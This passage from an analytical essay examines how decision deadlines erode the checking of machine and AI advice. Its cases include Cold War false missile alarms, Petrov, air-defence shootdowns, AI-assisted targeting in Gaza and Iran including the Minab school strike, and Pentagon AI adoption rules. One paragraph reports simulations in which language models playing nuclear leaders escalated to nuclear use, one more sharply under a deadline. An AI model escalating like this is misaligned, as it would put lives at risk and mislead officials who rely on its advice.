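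This avoids most of the delay of a separate first answer, because the clinicians were thinking during time they would have spent waiting anyway. It depends on evidence that arrives gradually. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that it is hard to choose when to give a recommendation in a real emergency, where the patient's condition keeps changing. Everyone in the experiment had a time limit, so it cannot show whether the benefit would be larger or smaller with more time.

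### Adding a rival

None of these experiments compares people who face a rival with people who do not. Swaroop and colleagues promised $3 to the best performer in each group, but everyone had the same chance to win it, and nobody could lose an alien to a faster participant. Haduong and Smith name competition as a subject for future research. The survey experiment with structural biologists did vary whether participants faced a rival, but it asked about plans for months of work and involved no AI advice.

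A suitable experiment could use Shaw and Nave's puzzles and chatbot with three groups, all of which lose money for wrong answers. People in the first group work alone and earn $1 for each right answer, however long they take. In the second group, the payment falls by 2 cents a second. In the third, two people work on the same puzzle, and the first to answer correctly earns the whole dollar. The opponent has about a 2% chance of finishing in any second. Waiting then costs roughly the same in the second and third groups, but only the third has a rival.

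If the second and third groups rejected equally few wrong answers, competition would be acting through what people lose by delaying, and anything else that reduced that loss should help just as much. If the third group rejected fewer, the rival would be having an additional effect, such as causing anxiety or a wish to win, and people might skip checks even when the prize was too small to justify it.

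## Warning and air defence: false alarms, shootdowns and war games

Missile-warning and air-defence crews have worked for decades under two conditions that the laboratory experiments lacked: an opponent may be about to strike, and a wrong decision can kill people. Most of their computers were far simpler than today's AI, but the crews still had to decide, like anyone who gets urgent advice from a machine, whether to act on it or look for other evidence while time ran out.

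### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

During the Cold War, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and radars that tracked the missiles. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup command post and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. A missile fired from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), one fired from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven minutes of warning.

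On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live display, which showed a mass raid with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Participants in a conference call ruled the warning false in under six minutes. Nobody readied the nuclear bombers, but ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

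A faulty chip caused the next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros in place of the number of attacking missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the sequence from declassified documents that disagree on some details:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
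|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a conference call |
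| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer brings more senior people into the call |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally rules out a threat |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. Officers could quickly check whether the sensors had detected missiles because the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, where an officer could compare that display with the one from NORAD.

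SAC readied its bombers anyway. Hart and Goldwater defended the order because bombers have very few minutes to escape an attack, and crews can switch the engines off again. Sending the bombers to attack would have taken many further steps by senior military and civilian leaders.

NORAD determined within three minutes that there was no sign of an attack, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. Podvig sees no reasonable explanation for either stage of the conference call. He thinks the operators followed their checklists rather than the evidence because the checklists had no step for a display they did not trust. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back and SAC readied its bombers again. It kept the alert going for 17 minutes, although the conference call had ended after four.

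Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounted a false alarm described to him by Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom, called him at 3 a.m. to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski had insisted on confirmation first, but he was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which matches an alarm that began at 2:25 a.m. and put 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen.

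Crews were used to harmless signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, about seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went to the next level, and none led to the conference that would have included the president. People who have seen that many false signals have good reason to look for an innocent explanation. But Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, found the "complacency" about false alerts disturbing.

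### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches in quick succession. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". No rule limited how long he could think before reporting an attack, but delay was very risky because every second he took left the leadership with less time.

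Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer, but operators who watched for missiles by other means had seen none. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks so easily. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he had often heard in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and the alert showed only five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing either, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because they could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon.

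Petrov reported a malfunction. He later put the odds that he was right at 50-50, and he knew only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. He told TIME that investigators eventually found the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles.

The popular account, in which one man prevented a nuclear war, is exaggerated, because at least three higher command centres stood between his post and any decision to retaliate. Soviet plans at the time also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. His report still mattered, because nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

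### When crews fired

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

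The check added little because the computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the silence was hardly independent evidence. Better checks were unavailable. The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

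The crew's simplest check would have been to wait. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the warning had been right, waiting could have killed them, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

The Army then added a check, which failed during the same campaign. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* that batteries began keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a "second look" before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires by itself, and one of them destroyed a US Navy F-18.

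When SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines in 1980, it still had time to discover the mistake because sending the bombers to attack required a separate decision. In the Patriot batteries, however, the order to prepare was in effect the order to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. If it mistook one in 1,000, more than four fifths would be wrong. Even a highly accurate system can therefore need checking when real attacks are rare.

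Slower firing would also have carried risks. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and Hawley accepts that defence against ballistic missiles is too fast and complex for people to control each step. The Defense Science Board nevertheless called for more operator control.

The short deadline was not the only cause. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had become less skilled at following other air traffic because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles. Army researchers also concluded that crews were prone to automation bias before the war began, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. They might have accepted the warning about the Tornado even with five minutes to decide.

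In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran says the unit had moved and its crew had forgotten to realign the system with north, so the departing airliner appeared to be approaching from the southwest. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the crew tried to alert the coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without the confirmation that Iranian procedures required, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). Air traffic control was receiving signals from the airliner's transponder.

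If this is true, the operator had no permission to fire and needed no analysis to see that he should not. He may have fired because he feared being hit first, but a shortage of time to study the radar does not explain his decision.

The misalignment also dated from well before the flight. Iran says the unit moved at 4:54 a.m. and was on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the flight departed. Other airliners had left the same airport earlier, and they would probably also have appeared to a misaligned unit to be coming from the wrong direction. *Command and Control Failures*, part of a Canadian government investigation, acknowledges that standby could have hidden the fault if it meant turning off the radar, but Iran never established that it did. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called Iran's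 scenario plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. The case is therefore much weaker evidence about deadlines than the Tornado inquiry.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases don't establish that people resist bad warnings when the stakes are nuclear and give in when they are lower, because which cases we know about depends on how they ended. A false alarm that started a nuclear war might leave nobody to study it, so every known nuclear case ended well. In air defence the bias is reversed, because shootdowns leave wreckage and lead to an inquiry, while a battery that correctly holds its fire rarely makes the news.

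A few good outcomes would be weak evidence even without this bias. If the four American alarms that reached the second level in 1979 and 1980, and Petrov's alarm, had each carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 59% chance that all five ended well. Petrov thought that luck played a part. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm.

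The Patriot's failure rate depends on whether one counts engagements or opportunities for error. By Hawley's figures, two of 11 engagements (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board estimates that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and errors were extremely rare relative to those opportunities.

The nuclear cases also show only whether officers could reject false alarms, because no real attack ever came. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have the same perfect record as one who checked carefully. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether controllers who were so good at spotting false data could have recognised a real attack that followed it, which only exercises can test.

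### War games and experiments

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, so removing a human check can serve as a threat. But this was a single exploratory game, with no version with slower machines for comparison, so it illustrates the danger but can't show how much the machines' speed added to it.

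Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a brief introduction to an AI system could make officers worse at checking it. However, the participants were members of the public, and the experiment did not compare time limits.

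In Kenneth Payne's 2026 simulations, three language models played rival nuclear leaders in 21 games with no human players. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further when it knew the game had a deadline. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to think, so the change came from the incentive to act before the end. An official who asks such a model for options late in a crisis may therefore get more aggressive advice when there is least time to check it.

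To test this directly, researchers could give officers a mix of true and false AI warnings, allow either two or ten minutes for each, and show data from a second sensor only to those who asked for it. Comparing how often officers asked under each deadline would show how much the shorter one reduced checking. Their decisions on the true warnings would show how much checking harmed their responses to real threats.

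### Would faster analysis give leaders more time?

Commanders who argue that AI will give leaders more time can point to the history of warning sensors. In the early 1960s, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites later raised that to between 25 and 30 minutes, and Soviet missiles did not get faster to cancel the gain. But missiles launched from submarines near the coast would have left only a few minutes, and better analysis could not have restored the lost time.

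Carrying out a decision takes time too. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 estimate that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's order. If the first impact were 25 minutes away, a president who wanted the missiles clear by then would have at most 18 minutes for everything else, including assessing the attack and getting to a telephone. If AI cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the president would gain three minutes. If a submarine attack gave less than seven minutes' warning, there would be no time for a decision, however fast the analysis.

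Earlier warning can also create a deadline. Once a country can detect an attack in time to launch its own missiles before the incoming ones land, planners may come to rely on doing so. This option entered American war plans in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, a nuclear policy expert cited by the Archive, thought that it then weakened older safeguards, including the requirement to confirm that an attack was under way. A critic in the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but said that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

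Rivals can also use up the time AI saves when both sides have the same faster tools. The claim that AI gives leaders more time is therefore stronger for a missile already in flight than for the hours before anyone has fired.

### Ways to widen the window

The easiest remedy is a second source of evidence that the officer already has. After June 1980, SAC stopped readying its bombers based on NORAD's display alone. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper, SAC now had to wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors' own data showed an attack. NORAD also changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to others. These changes fixed particular faults, but GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress, found in 1985 that false reports had not stopped.

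A second warning source helps only if it can fail independently of the first. If each gives a false alarm in 1% of cases for unrelated reasons, both will give one in 1 case in 10,000. If one fault can trigger both, the rate of joint false alarms may be close to 1%. Radar also confirms a missile from Soviet territory several minutes after the satellite warning, so waiting for confirmation leaves less time to decide.

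In air defence, much of the checking can happen before the emergency, without adding work for a crew with one minute left. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended testing each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that a failure would always trigger a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft.

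Lower alert levels can remove the deadline. Leaders who do not plan to launch before the first impact can wait for proof of an attack, as Soviet plans required in Petrov's time. Some of their missiles may not survive, so the policy is credible only if enough weapons would remain to retaliate. In a crisis, each side may also fear that the other will raise its alert level first.

Hotlines let one side ask the other what is happening. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a little-known American-Soviet protocol on urgent nuclear messages that took effect in 1977. It would have helped Odom little on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile and he wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes". That was hardly enough time to send a question and get an answer, and an attacker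 would deny the attack.

A hotline is more useful for explaining one's own alert. After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and respond in kind, and an American official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained to Carter five days after the November 1979 alarm. Washington could have sent Moscow a message within minutes of that alarm to explain why American aircraft were taking off.

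## Military targeting at high tempo: Gaza and Iran

An air-defence crew with a minute to decide can do little about its deadline. The planners of a bombing campaign usually have more time, because they choose many of their targets, including fixed ones such as buildings, before the first aircraft takes off. Yet people involved in the recent campaigns in Gaza and Iran have described feasible checks that nobody made.

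### How a target reaches approval

Armed forces distinguish deliberate targets, which staff select and study in advance, from targets that turn up during the fighting, such as a missile launcher on a road. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the United States handles deliberate targets. Analysts use intelligence and satellite photographs to add sites to a list maintained by Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. The list for Iran goes back decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can use software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

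According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), Britain also uses separate legal and policy advisers. The legal adviser says whether the military could lawfully strike the target, and the policy adviser says whether it should. No fixed rule settles the policy question, so answering it is harder to speed up.

The US military assesses the damage from its strikes in three stages. Cohen explains in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

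Several people can therefore stop a strike, but most of them depend on what an analyst wrote at the start. If a lawyer reads that a building is a naval headquarters, the lawyer will judge whether it is legal to attack a naval headquarters. Further approvals do not verify the analyst's description unless someone goes back to the evidence.

The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Albergotti reports that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of the system in late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders could then request lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance, and get new lists once damage reports came in. The software shortens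 nearly every step except a person's own review of the evidence.

### Lavender

The best-known account of AI targeting in Gaza is *'Lavender'*, an article that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham about a system called Lavender. It analysed surveillance data on Gaza's residents and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

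The officers said staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the system's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Analysts under pressure could ignore such a rule, so the denial does not fully rebut the officers' account. But the officers are anonymous, and the time logs that could settle the matter are not public.

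If the officers' account is right, the 20-second check amounted to rubber-stamping. It could catch only one kind of error, a woman on a list of supposed male fighters. It could not catch cases where the system mistook a police officer or a militant's relative for a militant because their communications were similar, an error the officers knew it made. The sample did check the system's overall accuracy. It showed that roughly one name in ten was wrong, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 if the sample was representative, but not which ones.

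At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts would need about 46 working days. A large army could do that if it were willing to strike fewer people at first. The officers said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that the army did not want to spend time and staff on low-ranking suspects. The earlier model predicts this choice when whoever saves the time bears little of the loss, and here most of the harm from a wrong name fell on Palestinian civilians.

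The need to strike quickly does not explain the limited checking well either. The officers said the army often bombed suspects at home because they were easier to find there, using another system that signalled when a suspect had come home. Sometimes the bomb fell hours after the signal, when the suspect had left again. In those cases, nobody checked again before the strike, although there was time to do so.

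### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They cite Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the campaign had reached 13,000 targets after a month.

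A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone spent on each, because many people work at once and planners had studied some sites for years. Whether the checks could keep up depends on how many reviewers there were and how long each check took, and neither figure is public.

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs four hours to update the file on one site. An average of 342 strikes a day would then require 171 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Fifty analysts could fully check only 29% of the targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven for the claim that the programme can now reach 5,000 targets in a day. Checking that many would take 2,500 analysts on the same assumption, and an army can buy faster software much more easily than it can train that many people.

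### The school in Minab

*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) reports that American and Israeli strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time and that, by the provincial governor's account, a school in the southern town of Minab was hit an hour later. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

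The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images showed that it no longer did. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's new separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and finds an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese summary of CNN reporting, says people were apparently playing in the yard in images from December 2025.

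The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least one American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note was not shared across the military's systems. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes, but the findings never reached the targeting database.

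Updating the target files offered one more chance to find the mistake. According to Yuan's summary, senior Pentagon officials pressed their subordinates for targets in the final days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Short of time, analysts first updated the files on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. Many lower-priority files were not updated, and some held information that was ten years old. Two databases displayed warnings that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency".

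### What investigators have published

Nearly everything known about the databases and the commanders comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Pentagon has published no findings. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). According to Shalev, he also conceded that day that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April. In July they were still demanding its release (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

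In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the inquiry, based on officials involved in it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the chain of failures in Bloomberg's account: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, adds staffing cuts, which it attributes to the same investigation. Until the Pentagon releases the report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to each factor.

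On 17 September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran said it had "reasonable grounds" to regard the strike as an indiscriminate attack by American forces, which is a war crime. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission rejected the possibility that a strike on the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. According to a Reuters report published by Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the investigators found that American forces had acted recklessly.

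These findings are consistent with the leaked accounts. If the database listed the school as part of the base, a missile could have hit the building its planners chose, and the planners could still have been reckless about who was inside. But the mission can explain little about why nobody checked, because the US government did not answer any of its three letters.

### Tempo, old data, staff cuts or AI?

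| Reported cause | Basis | Would removing it have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | Public satellite images, unnamed officials | Almost certainly |
| Rush to supply targets | Unnamed officials | Probably, if analysts had used the extra time on lower-priority sites |
| Staff cuts | Public record of the cuts, unnamed officials on their effect | Unclear |
| Reliance on AI | Unnamed officials, who disagree | Unclear |

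The outdated record comes first among the causes because military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. The pace of the bombing cannot explain why the analyst's note led to no correction in the seven years before the war. If CNN's sources are right, the rush removed the last chance to correct the error.

The United States chose the day the war began, and a base in Minab would still have been there a week later. Waiting does give the enemy time to move people and equipment to safety, but that drawback is small for a site whose current use nobody has established. The problem was decision tempo more than a short decision window, because the analysts had too many files to update before a date that their own government had set.

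Updating the files on missile launchers first was sensible, since those could kill American troops within hours. But commanders then had to choose between holding back the remaining sites until someone had checked them and striking them unchecked. Waiting would have meant fewer targets on the first day. According to Common Dreams, CNN's sources said commanders did not want a significant delay in supplying the lists.

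Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. More staff could have updated more files, and people whose job is to look for civilians might have started with the sites next to towns. We can't know whether any of them would have reached the Minab file before 28 February.

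AI's role in the strike is the most disputed point. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been on a list that people had drawn up beforehand. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a program that ranks the entries in an old database can recommend a site that people entered wrongly years ago. The original mistake would then be human, and the program would have passed it on.

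David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision. If so, the Minab strike supports what witnesses told Congress on 16 September, that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whoever approved the strike had the authority to refuse, but apparently nothing in the record in front of them indicated that they should.

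### Would a longer review have caught it?

Whether more time would have helped depends on what the reviewer would have looked at. Rereading the database entry for another hour would not have exposed the error, because the entry was internally consistent. Albergotti argues that without comparing new satellite images with old ones, reviewers making the final check before a strike would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

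A short check against the right evidence would probably have been enough. The wall, the separate entrance and the playground were visible from above, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. If comparing two images and searching for the address takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or two working days for 16 people. Real image analysis may take several times as long, and a school without a playground would be harder to spot. Even so, a military could finish this work before a war it had planned itself.

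The checks required for approval may therefore matter more than the time allowed for it. A rule could require that, before any strike, a named person compare an image of the site from the last month with an older one. This would catch mistakes that a slower reading of the file would miss.

Reviewers must also be free to report bad news. Cohen recounts that in 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. After Minab, commanders did not order the agency's usual third-stage review, and it had not begun by early July. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was in "damage control". An American official said instead that the internal inquiry was meant to replace that review and took so long because the failures went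 back years.

Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Reviewers who never hear about the errors that got through will tend to underestimate how often they happen, and so check too little.

### Orders to adopt AI faster

Analysts had little time to check targets, and the Pentagon was also cutting the time for checking the software. Its *AI Acceleration Strategy*, released in January 2026, requires the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not written into law.

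A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, followed on 5 June. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and repeats the one-month limit. It makes assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that it neither names an office to do that work nor funds it. If no office is responsible for assurance, meeting the one-month limit will usually take priority.

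Thirty days may be enough for a single, narrow test. Someone needs about 600 checks before trusting advice to be wrong less than 0.5% of the time, which works out to 20 a day for a month. But those checks would cover only one task, and staff would use the same model for many. In May, after its dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon also raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, testers would have a new one to check every 11 days on average.

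Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers were overdue for removal, and they don't want the old procedures back. But they argue that the advantage in military competition goes to the country that integrates a technology most widely, not the one that fields the newest version first. If they are right, the competitive pressure behind the 30-day rule is weaker than it looks, because a rival gains little from a month's lead. Despite the order to hurry, the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

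### The case for speed

The best argument for fast targeting is that some targets move. A crew can drive a missile launcher away soon after firing, and a launcher that escapes may fire again and kill people. A slow check does harm in such cases. Faster analysis could give a reviewer more time to check the target before the launcher moves.

Commanders decide whether to give reviewers those extra minutes or use them to strike more targets. The reports from Iran suggest that they chose more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that the military deploys these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. This is weak evidence without figures for review time before and after Maven, but it matches what sceptics of the time-saving argument predicted.

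A quick victory might also have justified the errors that come from skipping checks, but the campaign against Iran didn't produce one. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. Feldstein thinks that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A slower campaign could have gone worse, but there is no way to know.

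A third argument is that machines may make fewer mistakes than people. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, whose rare accidents attract more attention than the many that human drivers cause, and suggests that software would probably have noticed the changes at Minab. But even with a lower error rate, the total number of errors can rise if software increases the number of targets. For example, analysts who chose 100 targets and got 4% wrong would make four mistakes, but if software helped them choose 1,000 and they got 1% wrong, they would make ten.

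A military could set different speeds for different targets, acting quickly against launchers but reviewing buildings again before striking them. Summers wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgments must stay with people. If they agree on a rule in peacetime, commanders would still have to follow it in the first days of a war, when commanders in Iran reportedly set the warnings aside.

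### Using AI to check the targets

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes address the failure that Minab exposed most clearly. If one system contains an analyst's note that a site has become a school and another still lists it as a naval base, software can find the contradiction in seconds. It can also compare images of every site on a list, while people would have time to check only a few.

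An invented example shows how much work this could save. Suppose a list has 13,000 entries and 130 of them (1%) are wrong. The software flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong entries flagged | 117 |
| Right entries flagged by mistake | about 644 |
| Wrong entries not flagged | 13 |
| Hours of checking, at one hour per flag | about 760 |
| Hours needed to check every entry | 13,000 |

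Reviewers could check every flag with about 6% of the work of a full check and find most of the errors. But more than five in six flags would be false alarms, and hurried reviewers may start to dismiss them, just as warning crews do when most alarms are false. The sites behind the 13 wrong entries without a flag might be in more danger than before if reviewers take the lack of a flag as proof that the software has cleared them.

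The software also needs evidence that is independent of the record it is testing. It will find no contradiction if its newest image of a site is ten years old, or if a school has moved into a barracks without changing the outside of the building. Someone still has to order new photographs, which takes satellites and analysts away from the launchers.

In February, the databases already displayed warnings that the information was out of date, and commanders reportedly bypassed them, so another warning would not have been enough. Central Command's new flags will do more good if they block a strike until a named officer has resolved the contradiction, and if someone outside the chain of command later reviews every case in which an officer overrode a flag. Trainers could test this beforehand by hiding a few schools and clinics in a practice target list, demanding a thousand targets by morning,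 and counting how many of the hidden sites the staff approve.

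## Financial markets: trading faster than people can check

A commander can hold back a strike until someone has resolved a warning, but many orders on a modern stock exchange would be worthless before anyone had finished reading one. People on trading floors still arranged most trades in the 1990s. Computers have since taken over, and economists have measured the race between them to trade first in unusual detail.

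### Races that last microseconds

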